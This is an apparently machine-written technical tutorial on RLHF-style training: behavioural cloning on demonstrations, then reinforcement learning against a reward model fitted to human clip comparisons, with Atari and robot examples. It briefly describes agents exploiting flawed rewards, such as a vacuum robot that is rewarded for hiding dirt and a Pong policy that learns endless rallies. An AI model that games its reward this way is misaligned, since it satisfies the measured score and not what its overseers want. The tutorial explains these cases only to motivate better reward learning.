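# Pretraining Policies on Demonstrations and Fine-Tuning Them Against a Learned Preference Reward

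## What the method does and why it uses two kinds of human feedback

Pretraining a policy on demonstrations and then fine-tuning it against a learned preference reward is a way to train an AI system when nobody can write down a usable measure of success. A person first demonstrates the task, and the system learns to copy them. People then compare short stretches of the system's behaviour, a separate neural network learns to predict which stretch they will prefer, and further training uses those predictions as the score to maximise. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) used this sequence to train systems to play video games. Companies now use much the same sequence to turn language models into chat assistants.

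### A game with the score blacked out

In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, the player climbs ladders, jumps over skulls and collects keys that open doors. Fifteen times a second, a program playing the game receives an observation (the last few frames of the screen) and chooses one of 18 joystick actions. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, which is now usually a neural network. One run of the game produces a *trajectory*, the whole sequence of observations and actions.

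Normally the game also returns a number after each action, the *reward*, which here is the points just scored. Reinforcement learning is trial and error on that number. The policy plays, an algorithm estimates which actions lead to high rewards, and it adjusts the network so that the policy takes those actions more often. Written out, the algorithm looks for the policy π with the highest expected return,

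$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

Ibarz and colleagues covered the game's score with a black patch and withheld the points from the policy, so that the game could stand in for tasks that have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what the person wanted. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when the dirt is gone but can detect dirt only by camera, so it would earn the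 same reward for covering the dirt up as for removing it.

### What a demonstration conveys and what a comparison conveys

Without a score, a person has to supply the goal, and one way to do that is to play the game. A *demonstration* is a recorded trajectory of an expert doing the task, and *behavioural cloning* is supervised training of the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. At 15 actions a second, an hour of play yields 54,000 examples of what to do and when. Each choice among 18 actions could carry up to log₂ 18 ≈ 4.2 bits of information, but the real figure is far lower because a player who is walking right will usually keep walking right.

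A recording doesn't show why the expert acted as they did. An expert who pauses before a ladder may be timing a jump or sipping coffee, and many different reward functions fit the same recording equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) concludes that demonstrations are generally not enough to identify a reward robustly.

The other way to give feedback is to judge the policy's behaviour. An *annotator* watches two *clips*, segments of a second or two cut from the policy's trajectories, and marks one as better or both as equally good. The resulting *preference label* bears directly on the goal and can cover behaviour that no expert ever showed. But it doesn't indicate which button to press or how good either clip was. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a theoretical study, treats comparisons as weaker feedback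 than numerical rewards because they carry information only about the difference between two trajectories. Even the size of that difference is hard to recover. As Ibarz and colleagues point out, comparing 10 points with 11 yields the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

### The weakness of each alone

Imitation requires a skilled demonstrator. Someone who has never got past the first room of Montezuma's Revenge cannot record a useful demonstration of the second, but can probably tell which of two clips went better. For some machines a good demonstrator may not exist, and Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's.

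A policy that only copies an expert can also do no better than match the expert's play, and real copies are imperfect. In *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019), which describes a tool for teaching agents interactively, cloned policies often did significantly worse than the demonstrations they were trained on.

Imitation learning can sometimes produce a policy that outperforms its demonstrators. In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) trained one policy on several people of mixed skill while estimating how good each person was in each situation. The policy could outperform the best of them because it kept everyone's strong moments and filtered out the weak ones. The method in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) outperformed the best demonstration in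 8 of 9 tasks, but it inferred a reward and optimised it, which goes beyond copying. For plain cloning of a single expert, the expert's skill limits the policy's performance well enough to plan around.

Comparisons require much less of a person than demonstrations do, but they provide less information. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit, and allowing the answer "equally good" raises the maximum to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that one person giving 750 labels an hour provides a few hundred bits per hour. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan (2019) likewise argues that in robotics, yes-or-no answers are a very inefficient way to learn a continuous function of many variables.

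Even one bit per label is optimistic at the start of training. An answer carries a full bit only if both choices were equally likely beforehand, and an untrained policy in Montezuma's Revenge presses buttons more or less at random and dies. Two clips of that look equally bad. Suppose 95 pairs in every 100 are ties and the rest split evenly. The average label then carries

$$0.95\,\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.95} + 2 \times 0.025\,\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.025} \approx 0.34 \text{ bits},$$

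and none of it concerns doors if no clip contains a door.

Wirth and colleagues say that, in general, the trajectories shown to the expert should differ from earlier ones and be close to optimal. Random play is not close to optimal, but Christiano and colleagues still started from clips of an untrained policy. This can work when random actions sometimes produce visible progress. Random actions don't do so in Montezuma's Revenge, and Ibarz and colleagues saw no progress in that game from comparisons alone.

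### Why combine them

Cloning the expert first addresses the exploration problem. A policy that has copied the expert even roughly will reach the key in some of its runs, so the annotator has something to judge. The annotator's limited feedback is also more informative when it separates a decent attempt from a good one rather than one random death from another. Comparisons then allow the policy to surpass the expert, because an annotator can favor a move that the expert never made. In the Atari experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

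Palan reached a similar conclusion with a different method. It uses demonstrations to narrow the range of plausible reward functions and to help choose which comparisons to ask people for, rather than to train a policy directly. The comparisons then narrow the range further. In simulation, this was significantly more efficient than a standard method that used only comparisons.

Adding demonstrations does not always help, however. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* also reports a case in which combining behavioural cloning with preference learning performed worse than preference learning alone. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, a racing game at which their expert was relatively poor. The case for combining the two is therefore strongest where random exploration makes no progress and the demonstrator is good, and fairly weak where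 neither is true.

### The procedure in five steps

1. **Clone.** An expert records demonstrations, and behavioural cloning fits a policy to them. The result is the *cloned policy*.
2. **Run.** The cloned policy plays the game, and the trainers store its trajectories.
3. **Compare.** A program cuts clips from the trajectories and pairs them up. The annotator labels each pair.
4. **Fit a reward model.** Supervised training adjusts a second network, the *reward model*, so that the clips the annotator preferred tend to receive the higher total score.
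5. **Optimise and repeat.** Reinforcement learning improves the policy, with the reward model's output in place of the missing score. The improved policy produces new trajectories, and the process goes back to step 3.

Step 4 is useful because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for annotators to watch and reward directly. A reward model extends a small number of human judgements to everything else the policy does. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment.

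The repetition in step 5 matters because a reward model fitted only to early clips has no data on how the policy will behave once it improves. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all their comparisons at the start of training, one policy for the tennis-like game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

### How the method came about

Researchers used human judgement in place of reward formulas well before deep networks could play Atari. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) counts TAMER among the first systems closely related to the modern approach. In TAMER, people repeatedly scored an agent's actions and a model learned to predict the scores. In 2011, Akrour et al. and Cheng et al. independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, which replaces numerical scores with relative judgements. Fürnkranz (2012)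 offered an early formal framework in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

These methods were limited to small problems. According to *SP3O* (2026), many of them assumed discrete states and actions, a policy with a fixed parametric form, or a known model of how the environment responds to each action. Akrour's 2012 and 2014 systems worked in small discrete domains or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and relied on hand-coded features.

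In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind dropped the hand-coded features and used deep networks for both the policy and the reward model. They also asked people to compare short clips instead of whole trajectories, as Akrour had done, which let them collect roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took under an hour to label. Their method used no demonstrations, but Ibarz and colleagues added them a year later.

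Researchers first fine-tuned language models on human preferences in 2019. By 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT had established the sequence of imitating good answers, fitting a reward model to comparisons between answers, and then optimising the language model against it. ChatGPT was trained the same way, and the approach became widely known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the November 2026 edition of the book, Lambert describes RLHF as one component of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. For a language model, "pretraining" means the earlier and much larger stage of predicting ordinary text, and the counterpart of step 1 is called *supervised fine-tuning*.

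### Neighbouring methods

Imitation alone stops after step 1. It neither uses nor learns a reward, so the only measure of a policy's quality is how closely it matches the expert.

Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from demonstrations only, but it assumes that the expert is maximising some unknown reward and searches for one that would explain the behaviour. Reinforcement learning can then train a policy on that reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, consider this approach indirect and potentially slow, and propose extracting the policy directly from the data.

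Kaufmann and colleagues also object that, besides the trouble with identifying the reward, inverse reinforcement learning needs good demonstrations and struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Wirth and colleagues attribute the method's limit to its data, since every trajectory comes from the expert and the method cannot get feedback on any others. Step 3 supplies that feedback. The distinction between the two approaches is not perfectly sharp, because Ibarz and colleagues sometimes generated labels automatically by ranking a demonstration above the policy's own clip, which they describe as closely related to Ho and Ermon's technique.

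AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses some of the same steps. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), a network first learns to predict expert human moves and then improves through self-play, which correspond to steps 1 and 5. Steps 3 and 4 are absent because the rules of Go already supply a reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations, a 2018 algorithm for Atari, likewise starts from an expert's recordings and then trains on the real score. Ibarz and colleagues used this algorithm but replaced the score with a reward model. When the score is available, as it can be in Montezuma's Revenge, neither the reward model nor the annotator's work is needed.

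## Collecting demonstrations and cloning the first policy

First, a person plays while a program logs every observation and action. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) had one person play 42 Atari games three to twelve times each, for at most 20 minutes a run. Ibarz and colleagues reused the recordings for nine of those games, with three to nine runs per game. At 15 actions a second, the nine sets total less than six hours of play.

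The table below lists those nine sets. The last two columns give the scores Hester and colleagues measured for a program that learned from the true score without demonstrations and for one that only imitated the recordings.

| Game | Runs | Minutes of play | Expert's average score | Reinforcement learning on the true score | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4 | 43 | 16,204 | 5,401 | 366 |
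| Breakout | 9 | 12 | 38 | 275 | 3.5 |
| Enduro | 5 | 47 | 641 | 2,200 | 135 |
| Hero | 5 | 37 | 71,023 | 22,290 | 5,903 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5 | 20 | 33,220 | 0.1 | 576 |
| Pong | 3 | 20 | −8 | 16.7 | −20.4 |
| Private Eye | 5 | 12 | 72,415 | 154 | 43,048 |
| Q*bert | 5 | 84 | 89,210 | 20,694 | 5,134 |
| Seaquest | 7 | 64 | 74,374 | 1,863 | 196 |

The human "expert" was not equally skilled at every game. In Seaquest the human scored about 40 times as much as the program that learned alone, and in Montezuma's Revenge that program scored essentially nothing. But in Pong the human lost by eight points on average, while the program won by almost 17. In Breakout the human never tunneled through the wall to make the ball bounce around behind it, which is the strongest tactic.

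The scores in the imitation column are even lower. Hester and colleagues report that pure imitation did worse than the demonstrator in all 42 games, and among these nine it exceeded half of the human's score only in Private Eye.

### The cloning loss

Behavioural cloning searches for the policy under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i).$$

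Here $o_t^i$ is the observation at step $t$ of demonstration $i$, $a_t^i$ is the action the expert took, and $\pi(a_t^i \mid o_t^i)$ is the probability the policy assigns to that action. The inner sum runs over the $T$ steps of one demonstration and the outer sum over all $n$ demonstrations.

The logarithm is zero when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. It is −0.11 at a probability of 0.9, −2.9 when the policy spreads probability evenly over 18 actions, and −6.9 at a probability of one in a thousand. Training therefore penalizes the policy much more for confident errors than for uncertainty.

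Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the sum also measures how likely the policy was to produce each recorded trajectory as a whole. The game's randomness also affects that likelihood, but equally for every policy. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses this objective before turning to comparisons. Language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss.

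### The large-margin loss for agents that estimate values

The agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained has no action probabilities to raise. Its network outputs a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in situation $s$, which estimates the future reward after taking that action, and the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest value. Deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), the algorithm of Hester and colleagues, makes such an agent imitate by means of a large-margin loss:

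$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[\,Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\,\right] - Q(s, a_E).$$

The expert's action is $a_E$. The term $\ell(a_E,a)$ is zero for that action and equals a fixed margin for every other one.

Suppose the expert's action has value 1.0, two other actions have values 0.7 and 0.2, and the margin is 1, the value Ibarz and colleagues used. Adding the margin to the other two actions gives 1.7 and 1.2. The largest of the three numbers is now 1.7, so the loss is 1.7 − 1.0 = 0.7. The agent would already choose the expert's action, but the loss reaches zero only when that action leads by the full margin. A training step raises the 1.0 and lowers the 0.7, but leaves the 0.2 alone because only the largest term counts. With the margin of 0.8 that Hester and colleagues used, the loss would be 0.5.

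The margin is needed because a few minutes of expert play show only one action in each situation, which leaves the network's values for the other 17 arbitrary. Ordinary Q-learning moves each value towards the reward plus the *highest* value in the next situation, so it would pick the largest arbitrary value and spread it through the network. When Hester and colleagues removed the margin loss in Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, the agents started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

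Q-learning also needs rewards, but the reward model is not yet trained at this stage. Ibarz and colleagues therefore pretrain twice on the demonstrations. The first round lasts 20,000 batches, and the untrained reward model outputs small random numbers that act as noise. They then train the reward model on the first 500 labels and pretrain for another 60,000 batches with meaningful rewards. They keep using the margin loss during the later reinforcement learning.

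### Why small errors compound

A policy that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time on recorded situations can still play badly. Its first wrong move may leave the character on a ledge that none of the recordings cover. The next move is therefore more likely to be wrong as well, and the policy drifts further from the situations it was trained on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. Let ε be the policy's error rate in situations the expert visits, and let each step cost at most 1. Over $T$ steps, the policy's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\varepsilon$. One factor of $T$ comes from the chance of at least one mistake, which can be as high as $T\varepsilon$, and the other from the fact that a single mistake can spoil every remaining step. A minute of Atari has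 900 steps. With an error rate of 0.001, the policy would make 0.9 mistakes on average if one mistake did not lead to others, but the bound allows an excess cost of 810 out of a possible 900. Some tasks show this quadratic growth.

Ross and colleagues address this with an algorithm called DAgger. It runs the policy, has the expert label each situation the policy reached with the right action, adds these labels to the data and retrains. If the expert can recover from any mistake with little loss in performance, the performance gap between the policy and the expert grows only in proportion to $T$. But DAgger needs an expert to be available throughout training, a role that comparisons later partly fill.

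For a long time the quadratic bound was the standard reason to distrust cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for cloning with the logarithmic loss. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the expected reward the clone loses relative to the expert. $R$ is the most reward one trajectory can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the training can choose among, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The length $T$ does not appear explicitly in the bound, but $R$ grows with $T$ if every step can earn a reward. Even then, the bound grows linearly in $T$, whereas the older analysis gave a quadratic bound.

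The improvement comes from analyzing whole trajectories instead of individual steps. A clone loses no reward if it never deviates from the expert, and at most $R$ if it does, however early. Its expected loss of reward is therefore at most $R$ times the probability of any deviation. The older argument bounds that probability by adding up the error at each step, which gives $T\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss bounds it directly, and that it shrinks as $1/n$ regardless of trajectory length.

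They tested this on a simulated walking robot and on Beamrider, and the gap between clone and expert did not widen as the task got longer. But the experts in those tests were themselves trained networks, and the theorem requires that the learner be able to represent the expert's policy exactly. Human players probably don't meet that condition. Hester and colleagues found that in most games their network could not predict all of the player's actions even on the recordings it had trained on, and they suggest that people may use information missing from the four frames the agent sees. Their Beamrider clone scored 366, compared with the human's 16,204. The two studies differ in more than the expert, so the contrast is only suggestive, but experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) also suggest that errors grow with task length mainly because the learner cannot fully represent the expert, rather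 than because it has too little data.

Human mistakes are another problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers an expert who takes a stray action with probability η at each step, and a learner who tries to match the expert without these mistakes. The number of demonstrations needed can grow as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$. At a rate of one mistake per hundred actions, a minute of Atari would multiply the number of demonstrations by about 8,600. Asking the same error-prone expert what to do in situations the learner reaches, as DAgger does, avoids this exponential growth.

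The horizon-free bound also gives no useful guarantee for five recordings. With $n = 5$, δ = 0.05 and a choice between only two policies, its right side is already about $7R$, which is more than the clone could possibly lose. Work on robots also suggests that compounding errors are mainly a problem with small datasets. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that errors can grow as $2^T$ in the worst case, but *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding mattered much only in its smallest dataset, of 100 demonstrations. On balance, the newer theory removes the general objection to cloning long tasks, but cloning is still risky with a handful of recordings of a fallible person, which is what this method usually starts from.

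### What reinforcement learning needs from the clone

The clone only needs to be competent enough to reach the parts of the task that matter, because reinforcement learning will improve it. Macuglia and colleagues formalise how demonstrations reduce what must be learned from preference comparisons. Their algorithm searches only among policies close to the clone, within a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations. However, their analysis assumes that the expert is already the best policy, which is not true of a demonstrator who loses at Pong by eight points.

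The cloned policy also needs to vary its actions, because reinforcement learning cannot make an action more likely if the policy never takes it, and annotators cannot choose between attempts that are all the same.

An average success rate can hide a lack of variety. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from every starting position, while another always succeeds from half the positions and never from the rest. Both succeed in 50% of single attempts. Given ten attempts from each position, the first policy succeeds at least once from 99.9% of them, while the second still succeeds from only 50%. Pass@k measures this as the share of starting positions from which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

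Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, tracked pass@k while cloning simulated robot policies. During training, the success rate of single attempts kept rising or levelled off, while pass@k for large $k$ peaked early and then fell. The policies were becoming more reliable on easy starting positions but losing their occasional successes on hard ones. The team then compared the final version of each policy with an earlier one that had similar single-attempt success but higher pass@k. The earlier version gave better results after several kinds of further training. In one test, each version generated the same number of attempts at a threading task, and the team retrained on the successful ones. The policy from the earlier version then succeeded in 37.1% of single attempts, compared with 32.1% for the policy from the final version.

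Stopping early does not always help. Versions from much earlier in training had lower single-attempt success, and whether they performed better in the end depended on the task and on how much reinforcement learning followed. For language models, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) likewise found that pass@k with large $k$ helps predict the result after reinforcement learning. It also found that loss on held-out examples is a useful predictor, whereas Sun and colleagues consider that loss an incomplete guide for robots.

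### Posterior Behavioral Cloning

Sun and colleagues mostly choose among clones that ordinary training produces. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the cloning stage so that the policy still gives a range of actions some probability where there are few demonstrations.

Their argument starts from a simple case with a countable set of situations, in which plain cloning copies observed frequencies. If the recordings contain a situation three times and the expert moved right each time, the clone moves right with probability 1 and will never try anything else there. Three examples don't justify that certainty. Averaging over all the expert policies that could have produced the data gives each action the probability

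$$\frac{\text{times the expert took the action} + 1}{\text{visits to the situation} + \text{number of actions}}.$$

With 18 actions, the averaged policy now moves right with probability 4/21, or 19%, and takes each alternative with probability of about 5%. After 3,000 visits with the same result, it would move right 99.4% of the time. The extra randomness fades where the expert's behaviour is well established. Random noise of a fixed size does not fade, so it damages play in situations that the clone already handles well. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that mixing a small share of the averaged policy into the plain clone keeps the same performance guarantee and ensures that the mixture sometimes samples the expert's actions.

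A robot arm has continuous actions and never sees quite the same image twice, so counting is impossible. The practical method has three steps:

1. Train a group of networks to predict the expert's action, each on a different random resample of the demonstrations.
2. Measure how much their predictions disagree in each recorded situation.
3. Clone a single policy as usual, but add random noise to the expert's actions in proportion to that disagreement.

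Independently trained copies of a policy differ in a useful way. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (2026) found that actions pooled from three cloned robot policies trained on the same data spread much more widely than actions sampled from just one, which cluster tightly.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the method on 16 simulated household tasks from the Libero benchmark. To improve each clone, they let it attempt the tasks, trained a value function on the successes and failures, and had the clone propose several actions at each step and take the one with the highest estimated value.

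| Cloning method | Success before improvement | After 1,000 attempts | After 2,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior Behavioral Cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The two clones start out about equally good, but the posterior clone performs much better after fine-tuning. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, the same fine-tuning procedure raised the plain clone from 3 successes out of 20 to 5, and the posterior clone from 7 to 13. The posterior clone's advantage was smaller on some simulated tasks. On Square, its success rate after 2,000 attempts was 56.8%, compared with 54.4% for the plain clone, a difference within the margin of error. However, two reinforcement learning algorithms improved the posterior clone substantially faster on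 that task.

A follow-up experiment on a lifting task tested whether the posterior clone helped by exploring more informatively or by proposing better actions. Success was 82.7% when the plain clone gathered the experience and the posterior clone proposed the final actions, and 29.4% with the roles reversed. The benefit therefore came mainly from having better actions to choose from. That result may not hold for algorithms that update the policy's weights. All of these experiments also used a true success signal. With a learned reward model, a policy that tries more unusual actions will more often reach situations the reward model has not seen, and these experiments don't show how much that would hurt performance.

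### Checks before asking for comparisons

Ibarz and colleagues discovered by accident that a small misalignment between the patches hiding the score in the demonstrations and those in live play cut the agent's scores to zero in the games that relied most on demonstrations. A person would hardly notice the difference, but every frame the network received in play differed from every frame it had learned from, so it was outside its training data from the first step. The team tried to make the agent more robust by adding noise and strengthening regularisation, but each attempt significantly hurt performance.

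The safest course is to use the same code to crop, resize, mask and stack frames from both demonstrations and live play. If the environment is deterministic, trainers can also replay the expert's recorded actions through the live system and check that the resulting observations match the stored ones pixel for pixel.

The next step is to measure the policy's success rate by letting it run on its own. If the task has no score, a person has to watch the runs. A low cloning loss can't replace this test, because the loss covers only situations that the expert visited. Small samples can be misleading. For example, 5 successes in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 49%. It also helps to count intermediate achievements, such as reaching the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

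Variety requires repeated runs from the same starting point. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* gives the standard estimate. If $c$ of $N$ runs succeed, the chance that a random selection of $k$ of them contains at least one success is

$$1 - \binom{N-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

If 2 of 20 runs succeed, the estimated chance of at least one success in $k = 10$ runs is 76%, so reinforcement learning would have successes to learn from. If the policy succeeds often from some starting points and never from others, an earlier checkpoint or posterior cloning may restore the missing behaviour. If it makes no progress from any starting point, the trainers need more or better demonstrations before they ask anyone to compare clips.

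## Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model

Once the cloned policy reaches the parts of the task that matter, the trainers can collect comparisons between clips and fit the reward model to them. Each choice they make, from clip length to the scale of the scores, affects what the policy later learns.

### Clip length

Christiano and colleagues found that people needed a while to understand what was happening in even a very short clip. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. Longer clips were more useful than shorter ones, though less useful per frame, so the team chose the shortest length at which the time people needed was roughly proportional to clip length. These clips lasted one or two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to answer. Ibarz and colleagues used clips of 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.

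In the simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames, which don't show whether a robot is rising or falling. Two-second clips can also be too short. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid of cubes, their policy never got past the first level with human labels, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But the label on a longer clip covers more frames, so it is less clear which of them made the clip good or bad.

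### Choosing the pairs

The simplest way to choose clips is at random. Another is to choose the pairs whose labels would improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random resamples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed annotators the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. A label probably adds little when all three models already predict the same answer.

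In some tasks, selecting the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models differed most did worse than selecting pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that this method did no better than uniform sampling in Atari and slowed down the reward model's updates, so they dropped the ensemble and drew clips uniformly. A plausible reason is that the models' predictions also differ on pairs that are hard for anyone to judge, and labels on those pairs are unreliable.

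Newer methods choose pairs by other criteria. *SENIOR* (2025), designed for robot tasks, picks pairs whose motions are visibly different, so that people can compare them easily. *UBP2* (2026) scores each pair by adding the ensemble's average prediction to its disagreement. Suppose three models give clip 1 a 90%, 80% and 95% chance of winning. The mean is 0.88 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so the pair scores 0.94. A pair with predictions of 20%, 50% and 80% scores only 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74, although the models disagree about it far more. The rule therefore also favours pairs in which one clip already looks clearly better.

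The evidence that actively selecting comparisons beats choosing them at random is mixed. According to *SENIOR*, selecting by disagreement or by the variety of states has outperformed random sampling on complex tasks. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) got only a modest gain from an active sampler and kept uniform sampling as their default. For language models, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random and uncertainty-based selection under the same labelling budget and found random selection hard to beat.

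Uniform sampling is a sensible default, provided that the trajectories are varied enough. Adikari and colleagues ensure this by first rewarding their policy for reaching unfamiliar states. Here the cloned policy provides this variety. Its behaviour changes during training, so the clips have to come from recent trajectories as well as early ones. Some systems take both clips from a single episode, as in one of the 3D games discussed later.

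### Instructions and answers

Annotators need very little instruction. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and Ibarz and colleagues told theirs to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. Small changes in wording can matter, though. In a task with a simulated four-legged robot, annotators were told to prefer clips in which it was standing upright. Their labels produced significantly better results than labels computed from the true reward, apparently because the hint guided the robot towards a useful intermediate goal.

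*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests whether training annotators, or asking them a different question, brings their choices closer to the formula that the reward model assumes. It also randomizes the order of the two clips, a simple precaution against people who tend to pick whichever comes first.

The program stores each answer as a pair of target probabilities, μ:

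| Answer | Stored label μ |
|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | (1, 0) |
| Clip 2 is better | (0, 1) |
| The clips are equally good | (0.5, 0.5) |
| The clips cannot be compared | None; the program discards the pair |

"Equal" and "cannot compare" have different effects, though they may feel similar to an annotator. "Equal" is evidence that the two clips should receive the same total reward. An annotator who cannot tell what is going on has no such evidence, and marking the pair as equal would push two possibly very different scores together. If neither clip contains any progress, a tie helps the network learn that the differences between them don't matter. Christiano and colleagues consider ties informative as long as they are not too common.

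### From labels to a loss

The reward model $\hat r$ takes an observation and outputs one number. Adding these numbers over a clip gives the clip's total,

$$S_1 = \sum_{o \in \text{clip 1}} \hat r(o), \qquad S_2 = \sum_{o \in \text{clip 2}} \hat r(o).$$

Annotators never supply totals, so the trainers need a rule that connects totals to choices. They use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which assumes that the probability of choosing a clip is proportional to the exponential of its total:

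$$P = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{S_1}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference between the totals. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' rating points to predict how often one will beat the other.

Training looks for the reward model that makes the recorded answers most probable. If the annotator chose clip 1, the model gave that answer probability $P$, and otherwise $1-P$. Taking negative logarithms and adding over all labelled pairs gives the cross-entropy loss,

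$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, \mu_1 \log P + \mu_2 \log (1-P) \,\right].$$

Suppose the totals for clips 1 and 2 are 2.0 and 1.0. The difference is 1.0, so $P = 1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.731$. If the annotator preferred clip 1, the loss for this pair is −ln 0.731 = 0.313.

The formula assumes that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference grows. Real annotators sometimes press the wrong key however obvious the answer is. Both Atari studies therefore assume a 10% chance that the answer is random, in which case each clip is equally likely to win:

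$$P_e = 0.9P + 0.05.$$

In the example, $P_e$ = 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708, and the loss becomes −ln 0.708 = 0.345. The correction makes little difference here but a large one when the totals are far apart:

| Difference $S_1 - S_2$ | Annotator's answer | Loss using $P$ | Loss using $P_e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clip 1 | 0.313 | 0.345 |
| 1 | Clip 2 | 1.313 | 1.231 |
| 1 | Equal | 0.813 | 0.788 |
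| 10 | Clip 1 | 0.00005 | 0.051 |
| 10 | Clip 2 | 10.0 | 2.995 |
| 10 | Equal | 5.0 | 1.523 |

Without the correction, one wrong label on an obvious pair adds as much loss as 32 correct labels at a difference of 1, and training would distort the reward model to fit it. The correction caps the loss at −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0. The loss is also almost flat near this cap, so the wrong label has hardly any influence on the network.

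A training step changes the totals in proportion to the prediction error, which is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269 with the uncorrected loss and a label for clip 1. Because the total is a plain sum, this error applies equally to the scores of all 25 observations in the clip, whether they show the character picking up a key or walking towards it. The network can learn that the key matters only from many pairs, in which keys appear mostly in preferred clips while walking appears in both kinds.

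### Why a high loss need not mean a bad fit

For an "equal" label, the loss is

$$-\tfrac12 \ln P - \tfrac12 \ln(1-P) = -\tfrac12 \ln\left[P(1-P)\right].$$

The product $P(1-P)$ is largest at $P = 0.5$, where it is ¼, so the loss on a tie cannot fall below ½ ln 4 = ln 2 = 0.693. Even a reward model that predicts every tie perfectly has this loss on each one. If 80% of the labels are ties, the average loss cannot be lower than 0.8 × 0.693 = 0.55.

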